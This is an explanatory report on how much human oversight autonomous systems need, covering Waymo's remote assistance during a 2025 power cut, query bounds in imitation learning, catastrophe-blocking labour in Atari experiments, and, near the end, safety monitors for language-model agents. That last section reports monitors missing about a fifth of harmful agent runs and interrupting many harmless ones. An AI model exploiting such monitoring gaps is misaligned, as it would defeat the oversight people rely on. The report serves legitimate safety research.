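Driverless cars are the largest public test of one person serving many machines. In an unclear situation, such as an unusual road closure, a car can send a remote worker a request for advice. At most companies, the worker can answer a question or suggest a path but cannot steer, and the car's software determines whether to follow the advice. Some of this advice also serves as training data. Motional, one of seven companies that sent letters to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026, wrote that it can train its system on paths its staff have reviewed. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%.

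Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the most complete staffing figures. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. There are fewer cars on the road per agent, since some are always charging or parked. The agents answer requests instead of watching the cars. They usually answer each one within seconds and then return to a common pool.

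Waymo does not publish how often its cars ask for help, but its staffing figures limit how much help they can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Each week the fleet provides over 400,000 rides and drives over four million miles. Even if the staff were never idle, they could spend at most about 106 seconds on each ride, or just over ten seconds on each mile. The true figures must be lower, because cars would face long waits for help if the staff had no idle time.

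| Question | Published answer |
|---|---|
| Cars per agent on duty | About 43 at Waymo |
| Requests per mile or ride | Withheld by all seven companies |
| Time from request to answer | "A matter of seconds" on average at Waymo |
| One-way signal delay | Roughly 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, depending on the company |

The table draws on the companies' letters and on *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the senator's inquiry. The signal delay includes only the time data take to travel, not the time an agent needs to understand the scene, which is the larger part of switching latency. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. A count of requests would therefore overstate how much the cars depend on people, though agents may have started work on some of the requests the cars resolved themselves.

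Quick answers can be wrong. The senator's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies had all assured the senator that their cars would reject dangerous advice.

The letters also describe how the companies deal with fatigue. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, uses 12-hour shifts with breaks away from the desk. May Mobility gives its staff ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. The performance of Mackworth's observers declined well before 75 minutes, but they were watching for faint signals, whereas most remote agents respond to alerts. These agents are probably less likely to miss a problem the car has reported, but they cannot notice problems that trigger no alert.

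When many cars request help at once, the answers can be delayed. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and put traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the requests came in a "concentrated spike" and created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

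Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Emergency dispatchers who could have helped clear the cars also had to wait. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they called the company's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 stalled cars (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*).

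Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The queueing arithmetic supports that view. A ratio of cars to agents that works well when requests are independent gives no protection when a common cause makes many cars need help at once, and a car that stops to wait can make matters worse for the next one. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so agents may have had to free them in a particular order. Neither the simple queue nor Fleet-DAgger's priority rules account for this, because both treat each machine as independent.

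A company can respond by adding staff, taking vehicles off the road or having the vehicles request help less often. Zoox said in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people or reduces the number of robotaxis available. During the power cut, Waymo eventually paused its service in the area. It has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. That should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes some human checks in conditions the cars rarely meet. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often a remote agent's answer had changed what the car did, and Waymo declined to give the senator that figure.

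## The fewest interventions that theory allows

Experiments show how much help particular robots used, while theorems can show the least help any learner could manage with, provided that the task and the supervisor meet certain conditions. That minimum depends on the unit counted, which may be whole demonstrations, single labelled states, or queries (requests for the supervisor's action in the current state). Most of these theorems don't count the effort of switching, and none counts the effort of watching.

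### Paying by the demonstration

Behaviour cloning looks best when the supervisor's effort is measured by the number of complete attempts for which they supply the actions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra prove that no interactive method can beat it in general on this measure.

A simple case shows where cloning's own guarantee comes from. Suppose the learner chooses from a list of B candidate policies that includes the supervisor's, and the supervisor always takes the same action in the same state. Cloning discards every candidate that contradicts a demonstration. A candidate that would depart from the supervisor in a fraction p of attempts survives N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N, so survivors with p much above log(B)/N are unlikely. If R is the highest total reward for one attempt, a departure costs at most R. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

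J(supervisor) − J(learner) ≤ R·log(B)/N,

where J now stands for expected total reward. The older bound grew with the square of the task's length because it started from an error rate per step. This one starts from the chance of any error during an attempt, so length matters only through R.

Interaction may not help a learner prepare for rare situations. Suppose one attempt in 100 takes place in fog, where the right action is always to brake. A set of 100 demonstrations has a 37% chance of containing no fog. If the learner makes 100 attempts itself and the supervisor labels every step, the chance is also 37%. Missing fog matters even if a single wrong action does little harm, because a learner that has never seen fog repeats the mistake at every step. Foster and his co-authors find an exception for learners that use a separate policy at each step of the task, with nothing shared between the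 policies.

### Paying by the label

In the fog example, a fully labelled attempt of 100 steps contains the same piece of information 100 times. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, therefore count labelled states instead of attempts. Their method, STAGGER, is a variant of DAgger. In each round, the learner attempts the task, a program picks one state at random from that attempt, the supervisor labels it, and the program updates the policy at once. After N labels,

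J(supervisor) − J(learner) ≤ μH·log(B)/N,

apart from a small term for the chance that the guarantee fails. H is the number of steps in an attempt and B is again the number of candidate policies. The recovery cost μ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the supervisor acts from then on (the DAgger bound called it u).

An interactive label usually takes more of the supervisor's time than one action in a demonstration. If it takes C times as much, the supervisor could give CN/H demonstrations in the time needed for N labels, and the cloning bound would be RH·log(B)/(CN). STAGGER's bound is lower than this if C < R/μ.

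The table shows the largest shortfall from the supervisor's score that the bounds allow in a task of 100 steps worth one point each, with a million candidate policies (so log B is 13.8) and enough time for 10,000 interactive labels. A slip loses two points before the supervisor has recovered if the task is forgiving, and 50 if it is unforgiving.

| | Forgiving (μ = 2) | Unforgiving (μ = 50) |
|---|---|---|
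| STAGGER, 10,000 labels | 0.3 points | 6.9 points |
| Cloning if C = 1 (100 demonstrations) | 13.8 points | 13.8 points |
| Cloning if C = 3 (300 demonstrations) | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Cloning if C = 35 (3,500 demonstrations) | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| STAGGER is cheaper if | C is below 50 | C is below 2 |

The drone pilot's pace of labelling corresponds to C = 3, which favours STAGGER only in the forgiving task. But STAGGER needs each answer before the next attempt, so every label takes a separate round trip. If a round trip takes 60 actions, as assumed earlier, a label is roughly 35 times as burdensome as a demonstrated action, which removes most of STAGGER's advantage even in the forgiving task.

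The learner also has to make 10,000 attempts. At five steps a second, these take up to 56 hours of robot time, which Li and Zhang do not count. Nobody takes over during the attempts, so in a task where mistakes can do damage, the robot may break something long before it has learned enough.

Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated walking and running bodies, with trained programs as stand-in supervisors. On several, it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the two easier tasks. Halving the labels saves time only if C is below 2, although Li and Zhang suggest that interaction might still be worthwhile at C = 3 on one task. The tests do not check the bound directly, because they involve continuous movements and the theorem covers only choices between separate actions.

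Li and Zhang also combine the two kinds of data in WARM-STAGGER, which first discards the candidate policies that contradict the demonstrations, then collects labels as STAGGER does. Its guarantee is not much worse than the guarantees for either kind of data alone, and they construct a task in which it needs far less help than methods that use only one kind.

In this task, a car drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action sends it over. Sometimes it drifts onto a safe slope, where the right action leads back to the edge and a wrong one leads to a rest area. The supervisor never enters the rest area, so demonstrations do not show how to leave it, and a cloned policy gets stuck there. A learner without demonstrations keeps falling off the cliff before it learns to drive along the edge. A learner with enough demonstrations stays on the edge until it eventually strays into the rest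 area, where it needs only a few labels.

Li and Zhang simulated this with 200 states on the edge and 1,000 on the slope. At the same total cost, a learner that started with 800 demonstrated actions clearly beat both cloning and STAGGER, while a learner that started with only 200 still had to explore the edge first. On the four simulated bodies, with C = 2, a mix of demonstrations and labels also did best when its proportions suited the task.

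### Asking only where the answer is in doubt

STAGGER picks states at random, so the supervisor labels many states where the learner could already predict the answer. Selective sampling avoids this by querying the supervisor only where the learner is uncertain which action is better. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari et al., 2023) analyses this method for a noisy supervisor, who may give different answers in the same state. The margin of a state is the difference between the probabilities of the supervisor's two most likely answers. If the supervisor would say "left" 90% of the time and "right" 10%, the margin is 0.8. At 55% and 45%, it is 0.1.

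Their program, SAGE, predicts the supervisor's answer and calculates how far the prediction could be off, by considering all models that fit the past answers about as well. It queries only if an error of that size could change which action is better. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of queries over T steps is at most

T(ε) + r·E/ε²,

where T(ε) is the number of steps with a margin of ε or less. The bound holds for every ε, so one can use whichever gives the lowest total. The term r measures how hard the supervisor is to predict. For a finite list of models, it is the logarithm of their number. E is the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times that a new state can surprise a learner whose model fits all the earlier ones.

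With a million models, E = 10 and no margin below 0.2, the formula gives about 3,450 queries, however long the task lasts. But if the supervisor picks each of two actions equally often in 1% of states, SAGE keeps querying the supervisor about those states because its uncertainty never resolves. This adds 1,000 queries for every 100,000 steps. If both actions are equally good, the extra answers are useless, a problem that also occurred with Fleet-DAgger's cube-pushing robots.

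Even without near-ties, some problems require many queries. Sekhari and colleagues construct one in which any learner that makes fewer than √T queries over T steps makes at least √T more errors than the best policy. For a million steps, √T is 1,000.

For tasks in which actions affect later states, they prove that only the near-ties along the best policy's route count. Noise also strengthens the case for interaction, because the number of demonstrations needed to clone a noisy supervisor can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, their method performed as well as learners that did not choose their queries, and it used significantly fewer queries.

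### When a mistake cannot be undone

All these bounds add up errors as if later success could make up for them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies errors that are irreparable. At each of T steps, the learner's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner's chance of getting through the whole run is the product of these probabilities. The added risk is the supervisor's chance of getting through minus the learner's. The learner never observes the probabilities and learns only from queries.

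Plaut and colleagues assume that copying the supervisor's action from another state changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two states, so an action that is safe in one state is nearly safe in similar ones. Even so, they prove that in the worst case any learner whose query rate falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows, although the supervisor would certainly have avoided one.

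The proof divides the possible states, represented by numbers from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and a query in one section reveals nothing about the rest. With 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong guess has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But if the learner makes 1,000 queries in a million steps, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. These small risks add up, leaving the learner about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. Using more sections would make each mistake less dangerous but leave more sections unexplored, so the proof lets the number of sections grow faster than the number of queries but more slowly than T.

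This construction relies on safe actions that follow no pattern across sections. If the supervisor's policy belongs to a class that a learner could master in an ordinary task without catastrophes, Plaut and colleagues prove that both the query rate and the total added risk can fall to zero. Their algorithm queries for two reasons:

1. It queries at random moments and gives more weight to the candidate policies that predicted the answer. This limits the number of mistakes.
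2. It queries whenever the current state is too far from every earlier query in which the supervisor took the action it now proposes. This limits the danger of each mistake.

Without constants and logarithmic factors, the rates give about 100 mistakes when a single number describes the state and T is a million. Each mistake adds a risk of one in 10,000, for a total of 1%. These rates require about 100,000 random queries and 10,000 queries about unfamiliar states. The random queries can reveal mistakes in states that the learner wrongly considers safe. Methods such as ThriftyDAgger have no random queries, since they query only when a signal is high.

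For states described by n numbers, the bounds are of the order

added risk: (dL/σ)·T^(−1/(2n+1))·log T,

queries: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))·((d/σ)·log T + Dⁿ).

Here d measures the complexity of the policy class, D is the greatest distance between observed states, and σ describes how evenly the states are spread. When σ is small, the states can concentrate in difficult places.

### Actions that change what comes next

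Those theorems compare the learner with the supervisor in the states the learner meets. A robot that drove into a ditch could therefore score well by doing as well as possible from there. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) instead compare the total reward of learner and supervisor when each starts from the same state and follows its own path, without resets. They prove that the learner's shortfall is at most T + 1 times its added risk, because in the worst case a mistake loses all the remaining reward. If the added risk falls to zero, so does the average shortfall per step.

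This paper also changes the rates. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| | Plaut, Zhu and Russell | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) |
| Queries | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| n = 1, a million steps | 1% risk, 100,000 queries | 3% risk, 32,000 queries |
| n = 10, a million steps | 52% risk, 720,000 queries | 53% risk, 534,000 queries |

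The newer algorithm needs fewer queries but reduces the risk more slowly. When each state is described by ten numbers, neither algorithm is of much practical use at this length, because the supervisor answers more than half the time and the limit on added risk is still above 50%. Describing an arm with six joints that holds a ring takes about twelve numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and expect that initial demonstrations could improve them considerably.

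Earlier guarantees by Maillard and colleagues (2019) and Kosoy (2019) avoid this dependence on n by assuming a finite number of states, so the learner can eventually ask about every one. This is impractical for a robot with a camera, which will practically never see exactly the same image twice.

### Why a falling query rate is not a budget

The total number of queries can keep growing without limit even as the query rate tends to zero, so the agent may always need a supervisor. With n = 1 and the follow-up's rates, the share of steps with a query falls from 3.2% over a million steps to 1% over 100 million, while the number of queries rises from 32,000 to a million. At five steps a second, 100 million steps take about 230 days without a break. With n = 10, the guaranteed share would not fall to 1% until 10⁴⁴ steps.

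The guarantee also compares runs of different planned lengths, and the rate need not fall steadily within a single run. The algorithm uses the planned length, T, to set both the rate of random queries and the distance at which a state counts as unfamiliar. A learner with a longer run must therefore be more cautious from the start. If nobody knows T in advance, the program can divide the run into stages, each twice as long as the last, and shorten the distance at every stage.

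A supervisor therefore has to remain available for as long as the learner operates, although interventions become less and less frequent. Under stronger conditions, such as a minimum margin in SAGE, the total number of interventions can be capped, but nobody can tell in advance whether a real task meets those conditions.

### Learners that weigh possible supervisors

Bayesian methods don't need a measure of similarity. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible explanations, gives each a weight, and shifts the weight towards those that fit its observations. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use such a list to decide when to query the supervisor. Their learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the most plausible models of the supervisor assigns to it, and queries with the remaining probability. If one model assigns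 70% to left and 30% to right, and another assigns 40% to left and 60% to right, the learner goes left with a probability of 40%, goes right with 30%, and queries with the remaining 30%.

The query rate tends to zero as the plausible models come to agree. Cohen and colleagues prove that an event that would be very unlikely with the supervisor in control remains unlikely when the learner is. They acknowledge that training never ends.

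In their simulated example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The learner started with about half a million possible models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it averaged 487 queries per run, and no client left. That is 1.5% of the steps, but in most steps no client wanted anything. The learner queried on about 4% of the roughly 12,300 requests for a restaurant.

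*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies a learner that pursues rewards and can do better than its supervisor. The learner chooses the plan with the best worst case across the most plausible models of the world, and defers to the supervisor when the supervisor seems likely to do clearly better. If it is pessimistic enough, it will very probably never cause an event of a given kind unless the supervisor has caused one first, even if its designers could not specify that kind of event. The rate at which it defers again tends to zero.

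These results are consistent with the worst-case theorem, because that theorem lets the number of possible supervisors grow with T, while a Bayesian learner starts with a fixed list that includes the truth. Updating the weights on a realistic list usually takes far too much computation, and Cohen and Hutter present their agent as an ideal to approximate.

They also warn that a supervisor who watches for dangerous actions and blocks them may fail to recognise a complicated sequence that leads to disaster, even though the same person might never stumble into it when acting alone. This is a reason to ask supervisors what they would do rather than have them judge what the learner is about to do.

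### What the theorems take for granted

Each result requires something different of the supervisor.

| Result | What it counts | What it assumes about the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning bound | Complete attempts | Always acts the same way in a given state; policy is on the learner's list |
| STAGGER | Labelled states | The same |
| SAGE | Queries | May be noisy, but with fixed probabilities that a known class of models can describe |
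| Catastrophe theorems | Queries | Has a fixed policy from a known class; need not be perfect |
| Bayesian imitator | Queries | May act at random and change over time; policy is on the learner's list |

A learner with a low added risk is still only about as safe as its supervisor. A supervisor with a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal error at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps, and a learner with no added risk does no better. People are also slower and less accurate when they take over a struggling robot than when they demonstrate a task. Of these results, only the Bayesian imitator's allows for a supervisor who gets worse as they tire, and only if its list includes that pattern. The catastrophe theorems and the Bayesian imitator's guarantee also assume that the supervisor's answer arrives before the learner has to act, so they don't cover switching latency.

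Knowing the policy class is an equally strong condition. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, study the case where the supervisor's policy is not in the class. In some tasks of only three steps, a learner that always uses a policy from the class does worse than the best policy in it, by an amount that does not shrink with more rounds of labels. A learner that mixes policies at random can close this gap, although it may still do worse than the supervisor.

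One of their algorithms also limits how often the supervisor has to start work. To bring the average gap down to 1%, it needs on the order of 10,000 labels in 100 rounds, while a simpler version needs 10,000 rounds. If the supervisor labels each round in one sitting, they have to switch to labeling far less often.

The number of candidate policies also makes the bounds poor forecasts for neural networks. A network with a million parameters of 16 bits each can represent 2^16,000,000 policies, so log B is about 11 million. In the forgiving task, STAGGER would need 2.2 billion labels to guarantee a shortfall of at most one point, whereas real robots learn useful policies from a few thousand. The bounds are more useful for showing what the need for help depends on, such as how hard it is to recover from a mistake, than for predicting how much help an agent will need.

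The catastrophe theorems also require the learner to measure exactly how far a new state is from its earlier queries, though it does not have to know L or how to describe its situation in numbers. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. In their example of spots on an X-ray, if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, a spot of 3.1 millimetres would have to count as very different from one of 3 millimetres. A program that compared only their sizes would treat the larger spot as familiar and might not ask for help.

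## Human labour needed to prevent rare catastrophes

The catastrophe theorems measure human labour in queries, but employers pay for it by the hour. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made the first careful estimate of how many hours a person would need to keep a learner from causing any catastrophe during training. They call an action catastrophic if the supervisor would never accept it, even at the start of training. Reinforcement learning alone cannot prevent every catastrophe, because the learner finds out that an action is catastrophic only by trying it or something similar. A person therefore has to watch every step and block such actions before they take effect.

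### Blocking catastrophes in three games

Saunders and colleagues trained learners on three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the learner must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird, it must not lose a life on the first level. Learners without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

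The experiment had three stages:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the learner proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher blocked it. The game received a safe action instead, and the learner received a penalty.
2. A program trained a classifier on these decisions. From the picture on the screen and the proposed action, the classifier predicts whether the supervisor would block. The researchers set its threshold low, accepting some needless blocks in order to miss as few catastrophes as possible.
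3. The classifier replaced the researcher, and the learner trained for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the learners caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths per frame from 0.005 to 0.0001, a fiftyfold reduction that would still mean 1,000 deaths in ten million frames. The learner had reached situations that the classifier's training data did not cover.

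Wrong labels also raised the death rate. With an earlier version of the Road Runner classifier, the rate was 0.002. It fell to 0.0001 after the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier. When catastrophes are rare, a few wrong labels can affect a large share of the catastrophe examples.

The learner also never became safe enough to run without the classifier. Even after it had mastered Pong, it attempted a catastrophic move in about one game in 100. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers switched off learning and made the learner always choose its preferred action. They concluded that continued training made it occasionally forget how bad the catastrophe was. Blocking therefore has to continue as long as the learner is learning, which is practical for a classifier but not for a person.

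### The labour formula

Suppose a person needs t seconds to judge one observation, meaning one state with the action the learner proposes there. The classifier needs K examples of catastrophes, and the learner produces one in every ρ observations. The person then has to judge ρ·K observations, which takes

C = t·ρ·K.

In Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the classifier learned from 120 catastrophes. That gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or a little over four hours.

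After about 200,000 frames, the learner mostly avoided the forbidden zone and attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with such a learner, the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break.

| Learner | Observations per catastrophe | Seconds per judgement | Time to collect 120 catastrophes |
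|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner at Pong | 166 | 0.8 | 4.4 hours |
| Careful learner | 100,000 | 0.8 | 111 days |
| Careful learner, very fast supervisor | 100,000 | 0.1 | 14 days |
| Learner ten times as careful | 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 3 years |

A safer learner provides fewer examples of catastrophes for its overseer to learn from. With a careful learner, the supervisor would see one catastrophe in 22 hours of watching, and people often miss events that rare.

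One way to reduce this labour is to collect the examples from a beginner and reuse the classifier for later learners. In Pong, the same classifier blocked every catastrophe by several other learners, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. But this approach requires the dangers to appear early in training, and the rare errors of a careful learner to resemble those a beginner makes often.

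Human oversight may have to last a long time because a learner can meet some dangers late in training. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that a learner might need 100 million frames to reach them all. Even at a tenth of a second per frame, which they treat as the limit of human speed, a person would need about 2,800 hours to watch that many frames, or well over a year of full-time work.

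### Proving that failures are rare

Testing has a similar cost. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance has to be at most 5%, so

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If one attempt fails, the total rises to about 4,700.

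Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to show an accident rate below one in 100 million miles, which takes about 300 million accident-free miles. Waymo's whole fleet, at four million miles a week, would need almost a year and a half to drive that far. A major change to the software could make the earlier miles poor evidence of the car's safety.

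The rule also applies to a classifier that blocks actions. If the Pong classifier had caught 120 out of 120 new catastrophes, that would have shown only that it misses fewer than 2.5%. Showing that it misses fewer than 0.1% would require it to catch 3,000 out of 3,000. Collecting 3,000 catastrophes would take about 110 hours with a beginner and more than seven years with the careful learner.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs far fewer examples but still requires a minimum number. A person watches a drone's flights, possibly in simulation, and stops any that become unsafe. A program stores the state at each stop and later raises an alarm when the drone gets too close to one of these states. Conformal prediction sets the distance that counts as too close. With N recorded failures,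 the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), so guaranteeing a rate of ε requires at least 1/ε − 1 failures. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 1% takes at least 99 failures, and 0.1% takes at least 999.

In one simulation, the program learned from 25 failures of a policy that crashed in 52% of its flights. None of 50 test flights with the alarm ended in a collision. Collecting 25 failures takes about 50 flights with that policy, but would take about 250,000 with one that crashed once in 10,000 flights.

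### Getting examples faster

Saunders and colleagues suggest seeking out catastrophes, for instance in a simulator, so that fewer safe observations come between them. Uesato and colleagues did this with a simulated humanoid trained to stand, which fell in only about one of 110,000 attempts. Their program learned to predict which starting poses were likely to cause a fall, using the falls of earlier, clumsier versions of the humanoid. It drew many random poses and tested only the one with the highest predicted risk. It typically found a fall within 33 attempts, about 3,100 times faster than random testing. In a driving simulator, it found a crash within about five attempts instead of 1,000.

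The same predictor can speed up estimates of the failure rate. If the program tests a dangerous pose 100 times as often as it would normally occur, each fall from that pose counts as a hundredth of a fall. The estimate stays correct on average, even if the predictor is poor.

If a search reduced ρ by a factor of 3,100 for the careful Pong learner, 110 days of watching would shrink to less than an hour. This estimate is optimistic, because the search finds failures that resemble those of earlier versions. The search may take far longer to find a new kind of failure, and it cannot find one that the simulator leaves out.

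Logs of past catastrophes could also reduce the human labour needed. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, expect the reduction to be considerable, though they did not test this. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) gives some idea of how useful such records could be. A program learned from 200 recorded runs of 1,000 steps, each with a single label for whether its total safety cost had exceeded a limit. The 200 labels thus gave rough information about 200,000 states. The program then selected runs for a robot to copy, and 29% of them were still unsafe. When it learned from only a hundredth of the states, the figure rose to just 35%. The method worked so well because safety in these simulated tasks depended on a few simple features. A log may be less useful where the same movement can be safe or dangerous depending on details that nobody recorded.

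### When the last moment is too late

For the Atari experiment, Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that a person could all avert at the last moment. In Pong, moving the paddle up was enough, so the supervisor did not need to play well. Losing a point is different, because the decisive error may have occurred hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent that error, a supervisor has to foresee where an action will lead, which takes more skill and probably more time per judgement.

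Xu and colleagues compared two versions of a simulated puck that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. One could stop from full speed in a single step, while the other needed about 13. A classifier that checked only the next step could protect the first puck but not the second.

Their own method adds a world model, a program that learns to predict how each action changes the state. Before the learner acts, the world model simulates several steps of the learner's current policy, and the classifier checks each predicted state. If any of them looks too dangerous, a planner chooses a different action. With this method, the puck caused almost no catastrophes in either version. Someone still has to set the number of simulated steps high enough for the task.

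The world model also saves labour because it predicts what will happen, so the supervisor only has to recognise the obstacle. Each label took about a tenth of a second. Labelling took about three hours for the puck and a simple robot arm, and about five for a four-legged robot. To keep catastrophes frequent during labelling, Xu and colleagues withheld the penalty for them and sometimes started the learner next to the obstacle. Collecting labels this way with a real machine would create extra danger.

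Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use a world model to work out when failure has become inevitable. Let ℓ(s) be positive if state s looks safe and negative if a failure is visible in it. The program learns a value V that satisfies

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state)}.

If V(s) is negative, the robot will fail even if it takes the best available action at every later step. In one simulation, a robot arm knocked over two blocks. The failure was visible at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The program therefore has to take over while V is still slightly positive.

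The team also tested this on a real arm that lifted an open bag of sweets. With a policy that tended to spill, the program reduced the number of attempts with a spill by 63.6%, but the arm still spilled in about a quarter of 15 attempts. The training data consisted of 1,300 recorded attempts, including 150 in which the operator lifted the bag and spilled sweets. People had labelled the visible failures by hand. Spilling sweets does little harm, but nobody could collect 150 examples of a surgical robot injuring a patient.

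The method in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for real catastrophes. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated arena, with instructions to stay away from its edge. A world model trained on their recordings generated short video clips of what might happen. One contractor then spent 10 hours rating the clips, giving low scores near the edge. The resulting learner collected two of three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning. The contractors had caused most of the remaining falls while exploring, and removing those falls from the training data made no significant difference to the learner's safety.

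This took 170 hours of human labour, almost 40 times as much as Pong, though the task was harder. Rarer catastrophes don't require more labour with this method, because a person can judge imagined falls as often as necessary. The labour goes instead into exploring enough of the world for the model to be accurate.

World models are least reliable in unfamiliar states. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that in these states they can predict futures that would not happen. According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), a model that is too optimistic delays the takeover when the robot needs it most. Some safety filters also block safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three designs and finds that a separate network trained only on safety labels blocked the fewest safe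 actions.

### Letting the learner wait

If the task can pause, the supervisor does not have to watch in real time. Saunders and colleagues propose that a program block any action that might lead to an unfamiliar state and send it to the supervisor to review later. If one observation in 100 is unfamiliar, collecting 120 catastrophes from the careful learner would take 27 hours of human review instead of 110 days.

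This saving depends on the reviewed actions including every new kind of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues use a similar rule, which can be added to any algorithm that learns well when there are no catastrophes. However, their worst-case theorem rules out a general guarantee that reviews can become ever rarer without added danger. Waiting for approval also slows the learner. The approach suits tasks such as sending payments or deleting files, where nothing happens until the supervisor approves.

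### Replacing the person who labels

By 2026, language models could do the labelling for software agents, which reduced the human time per label to almost nothing. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark three points in each harmful run: the first visible sign of risk, the step that breaks a rule, and the last step at which stopping the agent would still prevent the harm. They used these labels to train a monitor that decides before every action whether to continue, ask a question or stop.

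The monitors still miss many harmful runs. Four commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic failed to intervene while the harm was still preventable in 18% to 22% of harmful runs, and they interrupted 12% to 25% of harmless ones. The larger of Gu and colleagues' own two monitors, which are much smaller models, missed 22% of harmful runs and interrupted 25% of harmless ones. In robotics, a hazard classifier trained on recorded data in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also classed a non-negligible share of unsafe actions as safe.

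Predicting the consequences of actions has not reliably solved this problem for software agents. *SafePred* (2026) introduced a program that predicts the consequences of a computer-using agent's actions before the agent carries them out, and reported safer behaviour. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested blocking actions based on such predictions, using four language models. On digital office tasks, all four followed the safety rules better. On simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed safely rose for only one of them. Blocking also required about six times as much text processing on the office tasks and three times as much on the household tasks. Predictions generally became less reliable further ahead, and preventing a catastrophe that nobody can avert at the last moment requires predicting it well in advance.

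In one test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations in the predictions with irrelevant text. The agent's safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its score for completing tasks fell by 10.5. Some of the apparent benefit of prediction may therefore come from obstructing the agent.

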